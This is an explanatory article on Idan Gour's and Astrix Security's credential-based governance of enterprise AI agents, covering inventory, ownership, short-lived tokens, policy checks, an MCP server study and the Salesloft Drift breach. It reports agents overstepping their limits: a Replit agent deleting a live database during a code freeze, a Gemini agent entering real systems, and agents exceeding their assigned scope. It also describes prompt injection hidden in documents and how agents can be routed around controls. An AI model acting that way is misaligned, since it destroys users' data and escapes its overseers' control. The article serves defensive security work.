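# Idan Gour's proposed governance practices for enterprise AI agents

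## Idan Gour, Astrix and the credentials that AI agents use

Idan Gour founded Astrix Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, with Alon Jackson in 2021. Cisco bought the company in 2026. Astrix sold software for keeping track of the accounts and keys that programs use to reach other programs. When companies began to adopt AI agents (software built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling other systems, with some freedom over the steps), Gour argued that they should control agents through those same accounts and keys. An agent can change a customer record or delete a file only if it has a credential that allows it to. Gour therefore recommends that companies keep an inventory of agents, give each one an owner, grant narrow permissions, replace lasting keys with ones that expire, and check what agents do against a policy.

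Both founders served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and Gour had also worked as a software developer at the security company Deep Instinct. *Astrix Security*, a 2025 profile in the business newspaper Globes, lists him as Astrix's chief technology officer, while Globes' *Cisco to acquire Israeli co Astrix Security* (2026) lists him as president. His few statements about agents consist of one long interview, some signed pieces and a handful of quotations in press releases. Astrix's marketing sometimes makes stronger claims than he does, and its numbers need more checking than his.

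### How an agent gets into a company's systems

An agent that writes a weekly sales report might need customer records from a sales application, figures from a database and a mail service to send the result. For the sales application, an employee clicks "allow" and the application issues the agent an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user or company grant an application limited access without sharing a password. For the database, an administrator creates a service account, which is like an employee's account but is used by software. The mail service issues an API key, a string of characters that the agent includes in every request. Security specialists call all of these non-human identities (NHIs), meaning accounts or credentials that let software, not a person, gain access to a system.

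Multi-factor authentication, the usual defence for people, requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. The sales agent may run when nobody is there to type a code, so the mail service checks only that the key is valid. Anyone who copies the key can use it as the agent does. A stolen static credential stays valid for months or years unless someone replaces or revokes it, while a short-lived credential expires by itself after minutes or hours.

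### From stolen tokens to agents

Gour's argument began with credential theft and later covered AI agents. In a 2023 article for Security Magazine, he listed seven attacks from the previous ten months in which intruders had used tokens or keys instead of guessing passwords. In April 2022, attackers stole OAuth tokens issued to two popular developer apps, Heroku and Travis-CI, and downloaded data from dozens of GitHub code repositories connected to those apps. In December 2022, attackers posed as legitimate companies, got through Microsoft's partner verification and used their verified apps to trick employees into granting access. That same month, an intruder copied some of GitHub's own repositories with a single access token belonging to a machine account.

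One of his cases fits the category loosely because the identity involved was human. In January 2023, malware on an engineer's computer at CircleCI, a software-building service, let attackers steal session tokens, which a person receives after logging in. The case still illustrates his point about multi-factor authentication, because the tokens gave the attackers the account owner's access even where two-factor protection was on. Gour concluded that companies should extend access management, threat detection and incident response to non-human identities, which he said had "little to no protection".

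In *Bridging the AI Security Gap*, a late-2025 interview on the Cyber Sentries podcast, Gour says that he and Jackson spent almost eight months talking to nearly 150 practitioners and other experts. At first they talked mostly about third-party risk, the danger posed by a company's suppliers. A security chief at one of their early partners complained that this undersold the product and suggested calling the problem "non-person" or "non-human". Astrix took the name "non-human" to the Innovation Sandbox, a startup contest at the RSA security conference, in 2023.

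Gour first brings generative AI into his published argument in *The Frontier of Security*, an undated later article in Cyber Defense Magazine, where he gives it as one reason new identities were multiplying. His advice there is still mainly about vendors. By September 2025, agents were central to his argument. Astrix was launching its Agent Control Plane, which issues agents short-lived credentials with pre-approved permissions, and NHIMG, a trade site on non-human identities (NHIs), quoted Gour: "To secure agents, you must secure their NHIs. There's no way around it." Astrix Security's website has a fuller version without his name, in which securing agents "must start with access". When the company was sold, Jackson and Gour (2026) wrote in *A New Chapter* that organizations adopting agents rely on "the exact same credentials we've been securing from day one".

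The reasoning holds well for an agent like the one that writes the sales report. The sales application enforces the token's limits whatever the language model outputs, so a narrow token limits the damage that a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. The reasoning holds less well where an agent has no identity of its own. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article that Cisco sponsored, Matt Caulfield, who runs identity products at Cisco, argues that employees who log in with passwords will give those passwords to their agents, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the person. There is then no NHI to secure, and the remedy is to change how people log in. Caulfield also observes that a valid permission can be too broad to restrict an agent much. For example, an agent with access to email can write to the board of directors.

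### What the study of MCP servers measured

Astrix's main evidence about the credentials agents use is a study of MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to tools or data sources through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol was released in November 2024 by Anthropic, an AI company that is also an investor in Astrix through a fund it shares with Menlo Ventures. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) recalls that almost all of the first sample servers relied on broad credentials that never expired. Skverer suspected that thousands of developers had copied the pattern.

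To find out, his team searched GitHub, which hosts most open-source code. GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers ran many narrow queries, by programming language and by characteristic strings of code, and sorted the results by the number of stars users had given. They found 5,205 repositories. Without examining the code itself, they downloaded each repository's README, the file that explains what a program does and how to set it up, and used a language model to assess from it whether the repository held a real MCP server, what type of credential the server used and how the user was supposed to supply it.

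About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages describe some 3,600 to 3,800 servers, although Astrix advertised the study with the figure of 5,200. Skverer reports that 88% of servers require credentials, 53% rely on static ones and 8.5% use OAuth. The last two figures are shares of all servers, since they add up to 88% when combined with the group whose credential type the model could not determine. The right-hand column below recalculates them as shares of the servers that need credentials.

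| What the README describes | Share of all servers | Share of servers with credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key or access token | 53% | about 60% |
| OAuth | 8.5% | about 10% |
| Credentials of unclear type | 26.4% | about 30% |
| No credentials | about 12% | – |

Skverer concedes that the model probably misjudged whether some servers need credentials at all, and that some READMEs may mention credentials only in passing. If none of the servers with an unclear credential type needed credentials, the share needing them would drop from 88% to about 62%. Static credentials would still outnumber OAuth by six to one, and that ratio is the study's most robust result.

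Of the servers that use API keys, 79% take the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. API keys and other static credentials appear in only 53% of all servers, so this group is at most about 42% of the total. Whether an environment variable is safe depends on where its value comes from. If the key is stored in a plain text file on an employee's laptop, malware can read it. Astrix's own remedy, a free tool called the MCP Secret Wrapper, also uses an environment variable, but it fetches the key from a secure vault.

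Gour described the results more loosely in the Cyber Sentries interview. He said "about 90%" of servers need credentials, which is fair rounding, and that most of these use hard-coded ones. The press announcement, *Astrix Researchers Uncover Credential Risk in the Majority of MCP Servers* (Katz, 2025), uses the same term. But a static key is one that lasts, while a hard-coded key is written into a program or file, so a company can keep a static key in a vault. A README can show that a server expects a key without showing where any particular user keeps it. Gour also described keys sitting in configuration files on laptops, which is a plausible result of people following README instructions, but the study did not observe it.

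Inferring company practice from public code is harder still. The sample gives equal weight to a server that thousands of businesses run and one that nobody has ever installed. It leaves out servers that companies write for themselves and services that vendors host without publishing the code. Skverer argues that the sample, at roughly 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers on GitHub, is large enough to keep deviations small, and that favouring highly starred projects makes the result conservative. But the sample was not random, which its size does not correct, and he does not test the assumption that popular projects handle credentials better than obscure ones. He also acknowledges that the estimate of 20,000 is partly a guess. The study is good evidence of what developers were telling users to do in the autumn of 2025, shortly after the protocol appeared, but only an inventory of a given company's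 agents can establish how many of them hold static keys.

### The other numbers

Gour and Astrix have also compared the numbers of non-human and human identities to show the scale of the problem. In the 2023 article in Security Magazine, Gour gave a ratio of 45 to 1 and credited it only to "data". In Cyber Defense Magazine he gave a figure of roughly 20,000 non-human identities for every 1,000 employees, or 20 to 1, without citing a source. When Cisco announced the purchase, SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Astrix Security to strengthen AI agent discovery and governance* (2026) attributed a ratio of about 100 to 1 to the founders' blog post, but the post on Astrix's website doesn't include that figure.

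These ratios probably measure different things, since read as a series they would mean that the ratio fell by more than half and then rose fivefold. One employee's connection to one application can involve an app registration, a token and a service account, which may be counted as one identity or as three. Cisco's sponsored article in VentureBeat, published five months after the 100 to 1 figure, reports that many enterprises plan for a non-human population only "several times larger" than the human one. Software identities outnumber people in all of these estimates, but none is reliable enough to use for planning a budget.

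At the launch of the Agent Control Plane, Astrix Security (2025) quoted Jackson, not Gour, as saying that "recent studies" showed 80% of companies had already experienced unintended actions by AI agents, from unauthorized access to data leaks. Help Net Security's *Astrix’s secure-by-design AI agents help enterprises manage compliance risk* repeated the claim. Jackson named no study, so readers cannot tell whom the researchers asked or how serious an action had to be to count.

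Astrix Security claims on its product page, *Access & Lifecycle Management for AI Agents*, that 97% of enterprises have had an AI security incident "tied to improper AI access controls". It gives no source, but the figure matches one in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). IBM found that 13% of the organizations it studied had suffered a breach involving their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those breached organizations lacked proper AI access controls. Organizations with both a breach and inadequate controls therefore made up between 12% and 13% of those studied. The 97% figure also doesn't show that missing controls contributed to the breaches, as "tied" implies, because it isn't compared with the share of organizations without an AI breach that lacked the same controls.

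Astrix also makes a smaller error of the same kind when it says that 20% of breaches involved "shadow AI". IBM's *What data leaders need to know* reports the 20% as a share of organizations, not of breaches. IBM uses "shadow AI" for any AI tool that staff use without approval, including a chatbot into which someone pastes customer data, so the figure is not a count of agents with credentials. Gour has better support in the report's finding that the most common AI security incidents came through compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins, which is close to the pattern he had described in 2023.

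### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced on 4 May 2026 that it intended to acquire Astrix. Peter Bailey, the head of its security business, wrote that agents were now "using (and abusing)" the credentials Astrix had worked on since its founding. Cisco did not disclose a price. The Information had earlier reported talks at around $300 million, while Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* described the deal as complete, although Cisco had announced only its intent. Cisco (2026) confirmed in August that the purchase had closed during the quarter that ended on 25 July. Its accounts for that quarter show $470 million in net cash spent on acquisitions, but they do not show which reported price was right, because the total also covers Galileo, whose software monitors AI models.

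Bailey planned to build Astrix's functions first into Cisco Identity Intelligence, which gathers information about accounts across a company, and then into the access products Secure Access and Duo. Astrix stopped selling new standalone licences on 30 June 2026, eight weeks after the announcement. Existing customers keep the service and support in their current agreements, and Astrix says the move of its technology into Cisco is still in progress. The VentureBeat article of October 2026 credits Astrix with discovery, which means showing customers which non-human identities they have and which accounts, permissions and secrets those identities use. The article credits Duo with granting agents narrow permissions, which had been the purpose of the Agent Control Plane.

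## Finding every agent, naming its owner and retiring it

Gour's advice follows three steps that Astrix calls Discover–Secure–Deploy. In the Cyber Sentries interview, he says no single framework for agent security exists yet and offers these steps as first principles. A company first finds out which agents it has, who uses them and for what. It then identifies the risks those agents pose and sets policies to reduce them. Finally, it introduces new agents with the right controls from the start.

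Discovery comes first because a company cannot decide what to fix until it knows which agents it has. Gour calls not knowing "probably the biggest risk", since an incident would then catch the company unprepared. If an unapproved platform for building agents is spreading through a company, he suggests that discovery include talking to the employee who brought it in, who may have built something useful.

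Gour recalls companies that told Astrix they had no AI agents. When Astrix checked, it found many. The transcript gives the number as "hundreds of thousands", but Gour may have meant "hundreds, thousands", since the host mentions 100 a few minutes later. The lower range also fits better with a survey described in Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026), in which 54% of organizations reported 1 to 100 unsanctioned agents.

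Gour thinks it is "very wrong" to wait until agents are in products sold to customers before securing them, as some companies plan to do, because the experimental phase is potentially riskier. In that phase, untrained employees are connecting agents to company systems with nobody watching. By contrast, he says, companies spent years training software developers and placing security "champions" in their teams. Choosing a vendor, writing a policy and training staff also take months, so a company that waits until it needs controls will get them late.

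Before agents became his main subject, Gour recommended in Cyber Defense Magazine that companies keep a continuous, real-time inventory of all connected non-human identities (NHIs). He argued that any employee can add a service and nobody can track the connections by hand. He also advised companies to coordinate their privacy, supplier-risk and security teams, to record in detail what each identity can reach, and to prepare activity logs, automated workflows and investigation guides for unusual behaviour. The article covers finding and fixing existing connections and has no counterpart to the "deploy" step.

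### Where Astrix looks for agents

In a March 2026 announcement, Astrix described four ways to find AI agents (Help Net Security, *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*).

Astrix connects to platforms where companies build and run agents, such as Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Bedrock and Salesforce Agentforce, and reads the agents and MCP servers registered there. This works well for agents that a platform lists, but it misses agents on platforms the company has not connected, including any that an employee uses through a private account. It also depends on what each vendor lets its customers see. Gour says in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic offer interfaces for compliance checks and that others have their own versions, with no common standard.

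Astrix monitors OAuth apps, service accounts, API keys and personal access tokens across a company's cloud systems, applications and developer tools, and infers from their use when an agent is behind them. This can reveal an unregistered agent that somebody connected to the sales database. An agent that borrows an employee's login does not authenticate with a non-human identity (NHI), although Astrix justifies its method by saying that every agent does. The logs may then not show whether the employee or the agent changed a file, according to ynet Global's *An employee or AI?* (2026), an article about a startup that sells a remedy.

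Shared identities cause a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its service for building agents, all the agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them. Someone relying only on credential traces could therefore mistake five experimental agents for one.

Many companies already run security software such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft Defender on laptops and servers, along with network firewalls and browser extensions. Astrix reads data from these tools to find agents that run locally, for example inside the code editor Cursor. The data can expose an agent that uses an employee's login, because the program is visible on the laptop even when the account looks normal. This method can't find agents on a personal computer that has none of these tools.

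Sensors must also be able to identify agents in the activity they record. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents an open detector, lists 39 agent products but acknowledges that the list was out of date before the paper was finished. It argues that the agents that matter most are scripts that call a model, automations written by other agents and MCP servers started on the fly, none of which are products. If a detector examines only the structure of processes and connections, a script that contacts a language model can look exactly like one that contacts a package index, a site from which programs download components.

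Astrix customers can add their own connections to software that they wrote themselves or that Astrix does not otherwise support. This extends the inventory to unusual systems, but someone must first know that a system exists.

Astrix claims that with this last method "no agent or service falls outside the inventory". The four methods largely fill one another's gaps, but all four can still miss the same agent. Suppose an employee runs an agent on a home computer, pays for the model privately and lets the agent log in to the sales application as herself. No company platform lists the agent, it has no credential of its own, no company sensor is on the machine, and there is no unfamiliar service to connect. The sales application might record activity too fast for a person, which would be a reason to investigate but would not add the agent to the inventory. Astrix's announcement gives no measured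 detection rate for any of the methods.

Companies tend to overestimate how much they know about the AI agents they have. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The title overstates the finding, because the companies now know about the agents they discovered. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents most often found the agents in internal scripts and automations (51%), where product lists are also likely to fail, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

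The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* therefore treats the list of agents as less important than whether a company's rules apply everywhere employees create agents, including in a plug-in or a feature that someone switches on in an existing application.

### From approval to revocation

An inventory entry in Astrix links an agent to the non-human identities (NHIs) and credentials it uses, the resources it can reach, and the person accountable for it. Astrix scores the risk and ranks fixes by how much the agent can reach and how much damage it could do.

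When the company approves the agent from the previous section that writes a weekly sales report, the analyst who asked for it becomes its owner. Her entry lists an OAuth token for the sales application, a service account for the database and an API key for the mail service. The system periodically prompts her to confirm that she is still responsible for the agent and that it is still in use. Astrix Security's *NHI Lifecycle Management* calls this attestation.

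When the analyst leaves, the IT department closes her account. The OAuth token may then stop working, so the report fails on Monday. The service account and the API key keep working with nobody in charge of them, and she may have kept a copy of the key. Berger (2024) warns of all three outcomes in *Employee offboarding*. To fix this, a colleague who relies on the report takes over as owner and authorizes a new OAuth connection. The company replaces the API key, and the service account stays as it is under the new owner. When nobody needs the report any more, the owner has all three credentials revoked and the agent removed.

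On its product page, Astrix offers to remove non-human identities automatically when an employee leaves, a vendor's contract ends or an identity falls idle. Removing every credential the analyst created when the analyst leaves would cause the failure that Berger describes. Automatic removal is safer after someone has recorded which processes depend on each credential, which is the part of the inventory that takes the most work.

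Microsoft has built a similar cycle into Entra, its system for managing accounts. Each agent identity can have a human sponsor, and sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. Access can have an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor can request an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. This default is sound because a forgotten agent doesn't keep its permissions.

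Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* points out that sponsorship transfers silently unless an administrator sets up notifications. The manager becomes responsible for an agent without knowing it, and the agent keeps whatever permissions it had. The inventory would list an owner for every agent but could still be wrong about who is looking after this one. In the survey that Token Security paid for, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

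### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, intruders stole data from companies that used Drift, an AI agent that chats with potential buyers on a company's website. Drift belonged to Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

The intrusion began at the vendor. The security firm Mandiant, whose findings appear in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, traced it to March 2025, when the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. Over the next few months they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18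 August. The intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and keys that would open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That number includes companies whose defences held. The incident reports do not describe any manipulation of the chatbot's language model. Once the intruders had the agent's tokens, they didn't need the agent, which supports Gour's view that credentials deserve attention first.

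Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but Drift's token still worked in August, and the intruders used it to copy customer contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop (*Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*) that the company had planned to retire the token by the end of August and had deliberately waited to make sure nothing still used it. Revoking the token when Zscaler stopped using Drift would have prevented the theft. If a system lets an administrator disable an identity and turn it back on, as Microsoft's does for agents, a company can check whether anything still depends on it without leaving the credential active.

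Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was still using Drift, so prompt offboarding would not have helped. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruders first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, explored it over several days, and copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the tokens had been revoked. An inventory would not have prevented the theft, because it would have listed Drift as an approved application with an owner. Narrower permissions, or an alert in the five days between the first login and the export, might have reduced the theft. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places.

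Okta, which sells identity software, faced the same attack and lost nothing. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), it had configured Salesforce to accept the Drift token only from approved internet addresses, and the intruders connected from elsewhere. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* notes that Drift had published its address ranges beforehand, so other customers could have done the same. But the restriction takes a lot of work to set up, and many software vendors do not offer it.

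Only Salesloft could protect its GitHub account and the store of tokens. Questioning vendors about non-human identities (NHIs), as Gour advises, would probably not have exposed the weakness. Curry said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

Gour claims that unsupervised experiments may be the riskier phase. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, argues instead that the real danger is approved agents that lack an identity of their own. Kolhe leads strategy for Okta's agent products, so he, like Gour, has a commercial interest in his argument. The Drift breach partly supports him, because Drift's customers had approved it. However, Drift had its own user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, so a missing identity was not the problem there. Kolhe also writes that Drift's tokens had stayed active for months after the work they served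 had ended. But Zscaler's token had outlived its use by weeks, and Cloudflare's was still in use.

### Controls that rise with importance

Gour thinks it is impractical to give every agent the strictest controls. An agent that helps one employee can start with light controls, and the company should monitor and restrict it more as it becomes more important to the business or gains more privileges. At the strict end, he says, a publicly traded company must ensure its agents cannot change the figures in its financial reports. In the Token Security survey, 53% of companies already let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier actions.

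This rule is in tension with Gour's warning about experiments, because the agents that matter least to the business would get the lightest controls during experimentation, which he considers potentially the most dangerous phase. The two are compatible if every agent, however minor, has an inventory entry and an owner, and only the stricter controls depend on its grade.

An agent's importance is a poor guide to the damage it can cause. A chat window on a marketing page would rank low on most lists of critical systems, but Cloudflare's chat window had a token that could read support cases, and customers had pasted secrets into some of them. Attackers stole text from the cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in it. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Astrix's scoring, which is based on what an agent can reach, would suit this example better than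 Gour's emphasis on importance, but only if the scoring accounted for what the support cases contained.

An agent's risk can also change after someone has graded it, for example if an employee connects another tool to it or a second department starts to depend on its output. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey paid for by the security vendor Zenity, found that more than half of organizations reported agents going beyond their assigned tasks. Continuous discovery can detect a new credential or a wider permission and prompt a new grade. It is less likely to detect that customers have started pasting passwords into a text field the agent could already read. Expiry dates like Microsoft's force a review at set times, regardless of what has changed, but the old grade will stay in place if a sponsor approves every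 extension without checking the agent.

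## How the Agent Control Plane limits what agents can do

Astrix built the Agent Control Plane (ACP) for the last of Gour's three steps, which is to introduce new agents with controls already in place. *Meet Astrix's AI Agent Control Plane (ACP)* (Katz, 2025) describes how it worked when it launched on 16 September.

An administrator first writes a permission profile for one kind of agent. The form pictured in the launch post has fields for a name, a department, internet addresses and permissions. A profile for an agent that writes a weekly sales report might let it read customer records and sales figures, but only from the company's own network. This follows the principle of least privilege, because the administrator grants only the permissions the task needs.

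A developer then launches an agent with their preferred tool and picks one of the approved profiles. According to an article Astrix contributed to The Hacker News, developers request access through an API or by typing a command. Since an administrator has already approved the profile, nobody has to review each agent from scratch.

ACP then gives the agent a short-lived credential with only the profile's permissions. With just-in-time access, the agent holds a permission only while it needs it for a task, so the sales agent could read the database only while it writes the report on Monday morning. In VentureBeat, Caulfield describes a stricter example, in which an agent may merge one change into one GitHub repository during the next five minutes and do nothing else.

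Finally, the agent appears in Astrix's inventory with its profile attached. Astrix logs what the agent does, and an administrator can adjust or revoke its access. Neither the launch post nor the product page, Astrix Security's *Agent Control Plane*, gives the tokens' lifetime.

### Checking each action

An agent can still take any action its credential allows, so in March 2026 Astrix added Agent Policies, which check an action before it executes. *Set and enforce access policy for AI agents* (Granot, 2026) explains how this works in the code editor Cursor. When an agent in Cursor is about to use a tool through an MCP server, Cursor pauses and Astrix compares the request with the company's rules. A rule can depend on the user, the user's department, the platform the agent runs on and the type of resource it is trying to access.

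In one of Granot's examples, a contractor's agent tries to fetch a document from Notion, an application for shared notes. The contractor has no approval for this, so Astrix blocks the request before it leaves the laptop. A sales employee who has approval asks Cursor to save a draft email in Notion, and Astrix allows it. Another sales employee's agent connects to Sentry, which engineers use to track software errors. A company rule flags this connection but doesn't block it, so Astrix lets the agent in, records a violation, and raises the agent's risk score.

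Astrix applies the first rule that matches. If an administrator ranks "allow the sales department to use Notion" above "block contractors from Notion", a contractor who works in sales can use Notion. If no rule matches, a default rule flags the action and lets it proceed.

Flags help only if someone reads them. *Building a Security Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* (Cam-Winget, 2026) describes a Cisco survey of 1,380 IT and security leaders, in which 24% reported an incident in the past year involving improper access by an agent or another non-human identity (NHI). Only 9% had fully connected NHI activity to their systems for detecting and responding to attacks, and 39% had not connected it at all.

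The check in Granot's examples runs when Cursor calls an MCP server. An agent that instead ran a script with its own API key would not trigger the check. VentureBeat warns more generally that anyone who can create an API key can route an agent around a company's controls.

When Astrix announced Agent Policies, Help Net Security quoted Gour saying that agents now "write, delete, and execute across systems". He described finding every agent and controlling every action as "what a real agent control plane looks like". By that standard, the Agent Control Plane (ACP) that Astrix had launched six months earlier was incomplete, because it controlled new agents' access but not each action they took. Katz had written that ACP "completes" Astrix's platform for agent security.

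A check outside the model is useful because the model's own reasoning cannot override it. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software company Coralogix, makes this argument in *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, an interview with Zorz (2026). He cites a test in which an agent built on Google's Gemini was meant to stay inside a controlled environment. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognized the mistake and stopped. Assaraf thinks the test needed an isolated network, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before each action.

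In 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit did more damage when it deleted the live database of the company SaaStr, according to the trade site NHI Mgmt Group (NHIMG). This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. A credential that expired after 15 minutes would have made little difference, because the agent was using its own access. A read-only permission would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule blocking agents from the live database, if someone had written it before the freeze.

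### An agent that may read the accounts but not change them

Gour's most concrete example of a limit is that a publicly traded company's agents must not alter its financial reports. He told Cyber Sentries that such a company must audit its agents as it audits people, and that an agent's belief that other figures would look better doesn't justify changing them. He also mentions read-only access as a typical policy.

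Suppose such a company wants an agent to draft the commentary on its quarterly results. The administrator creates a profile that only permits reading the ledger, the company's record of its transactions. The agent concludes that an expense is in the wrong category and tries to move it. The accounting system rejects the change because the agent's token doesn't include write permission. The system would also block the agent if it tried to raise the revenue figure because of an instruction that an outsider had hidden in an invoice.

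The four criteria that Astrix lists for Agent Policies rules do not include whether the agent is reading or writing. A rule could keep the marketing department's agents out of the accounting system, but the finance agent needs access, and only its token determines whether it can alter data as well as read it. Assaraf described a finer check to Zorz, in which the software might allow a read-only query automatically, ask a person to approve a change and block a destructive action.

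A read-only token stops the agent from changing the ledger, but the agent can still misstate a figure in the report if it writes its commentary straight into the draft that the company will publish. The company could have the agent save its text elsewhere and ask an employee to check each figure against the ledger before copying the text into the draft. The token also doesn't stop an agent that can send email from leaking unpublished results, so the profile should leave out email.

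### Ninety days against fifteen minutes

The table below compares a token that expires after 15 minutes with a static key that a company replaces every 90 days. Both lifetimes are illustrative and do not come from Astrix.

| Illustration | Static key, replaced every 90 days | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a thief can use it | 129,600 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average time left if stolen at a random moment | 64,800 minutes (45 days) | 7.5 minutes |

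The key lasts 8,640 times as long as the token, but the difference in harm can be much smaller. In the Drift breach, one 15-minute token would have given the intruders enough time to copy Cloudflare's support cases, although they would have needed many to explore its Salesforce system for days.

Security also depends on who can renew the token. OAuth systems commonly issue a short-lived access token with a much longer-lived refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep getting in until someone revokes it. A company buying a product like ACP should ask how soon each token expires and how long an agent can keep renewing its access without new approval.

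The Cloud Security Alliance recommends tying each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a copied token is useless without the key. It also recommends limiting how many times an agent can renew its token, logging every renewal, and preventing renewals from adding permissions. The Alliance wants tokens to expire when a task ends, because otherwise an agent that finishes in two minutes leaves a 15-minute token valid for another 13.

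It calculates that 100 agents working at once, each doing 1,000 such tasks a day, would leave tokens valid for a total of 21,666 hours longer than needed each day. But 1,000 two-minute tasks take 2,000 minutes, and a day has only 1,440. At most 720 tasks fit, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours, still a lot of needless exposure.

These limits don't help much if an attacker controls the agent itself, for example by hiding an instruction in a document the agent reads. The agent then requests a token under its usual profile, and ACP would issue it because the request comes from the right agent with the right private key. When the token expires, the agent requests another. A cap on renewals may interrupt the attack until the agent's next task. NHI Mgmt Group points out that such attacks often don't trigger identity alerts, since both the identity and its permissions are valid.

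Anthropic, an investor in Astrix, makes a similar point in a guide for companies, which the newsletter agenticmesh quotes in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*: "traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". If an attacker controls the agent, narrow permissions matter more than short-lived tokens, because they limit what the agent can do however often it renews its tokens.

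### The MCP Secret Wrapper

Astrix published the MCP Secret Wrapper alongside its study of MCP servers in October 2025. The tool's README, Astrix Security's *@astrixsecurity/mcp-secret-wrapper*, shows how to replace a plain-text GitHub personal access token in a configuration file with the token's location in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault for passwords and keys. When someone starts the MCP server, the wrapper fetches the token from the vault, puts it in an environment variable and launches the server.

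Gour told Cyber Sentries that the wrapper fetches credentials "just in time". This differs from just-in-time access, in which the permission lasts only as long as the task, because the wrapper fetches a secret that already exists. In the README's example, that secret is a personal access token, and fetching it doesn't change its permissions or expiry date.

Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not address how much access secrets grant or how long they last. He suggests having the vault replace them automatically, which AWS offers as a separate function that runs on a schedule the customer sets. He adds that replacing a secret does not affect the MCP server. This is true if the server starts after the change, but one that is already running would keep the old token in its environment variable until someone restarted it.

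Astrix Security also claims in the README that no secrets are present on the local machine. That is true of the configuration file, so an employee who shares it by accident no longer reveals the token. But the running server still has the token in memory, and malware running under the employee's account might also fetch it using whatever the laptop uses to log in to AWS. Astrix advertises support for vaults from HashiCorp, Microsoft and Google, but a table in the README marks all three as "planned".

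AWS now has a comparable tool for coding agents, described in *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*. The agent writes a reference where the secret should go, and a script fills in the value when the command runs, so the agent can use a password in a command without first retrieving it. This method does not make the password expire sooner either.

### Every agent, or only the important ones

In the launch post, Katz promises just-in-time access and narrow, expiring credentials for "every AI agent". That is hard to reconcile with Gour's view that the strictest controls are impractical for all agents. Later that year, Gour told Cyber Sentries that companies need to think more about just-in-time access as they move from agents for their own staff to agents in products for customers.

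Near the top of its product page, Astrix Security offers short-lived credentials to "every agent and workload", but further down it offers expiring tokens to "managed agents". The narrower claim is accurate, because an unmanaged agent, such as one an employee connected without telling anyone, keeps its old credentials until the security team finds it and brings it into ACP.

Gour's view still conflicts with the launch post over agents that ACP does manage. The best way to reconcile them is to separate controls by how much work they take. Once a company has automated short-lived credentials, giving them to one more minor agent takes little work, so they make a sensible default. Approving sensitive actions, reading flags and writing a separate profile for each task all take people's time, so it makes sense to focus them on the agents that could do the most damage.

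Some services would prevent even that default. If a mail service issues only API keys that never expire, ACP cannot make them expire, though it could replace them often if the service allows that. More than half of the MCP servers in Skverer's study relied on static credentials, yet neither Katz nor the product page explains how ACP handles a service that offers only those.

### Agents whose aims shift

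Amir Ofek, who runs the rival startup aizome, thinks this approach doesn't account for what is new about agents. In a 2026 SC Media segment that his company sponsored, he argues that identity governance developed around predictable software. A service account does what it was configured to do, so an administrator can set its permissions in advance. But an agent plans its own steps, and its aims can change mid-task. Ofek accepts that companies should give agents owners and narrow permissions, but he considers this "insufficient".

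NHI Mgmt Group explains aizome's reasoning in more detail. If nobody can predict which systems an agent will need, its permissions will be either too broad to be safe or too narrow to be useful. A valid token also doesn't show why the agent is acting. When one task involves an OAuth token, an API key and a cloud account, each system checks its own credential and none has information about the whole task. For example, if a manager asks the sales agent why sales fell in one region, it may start reading individual customers' complaints. Its access to customer records permits this, although the analyst only had weekly totals in mind.

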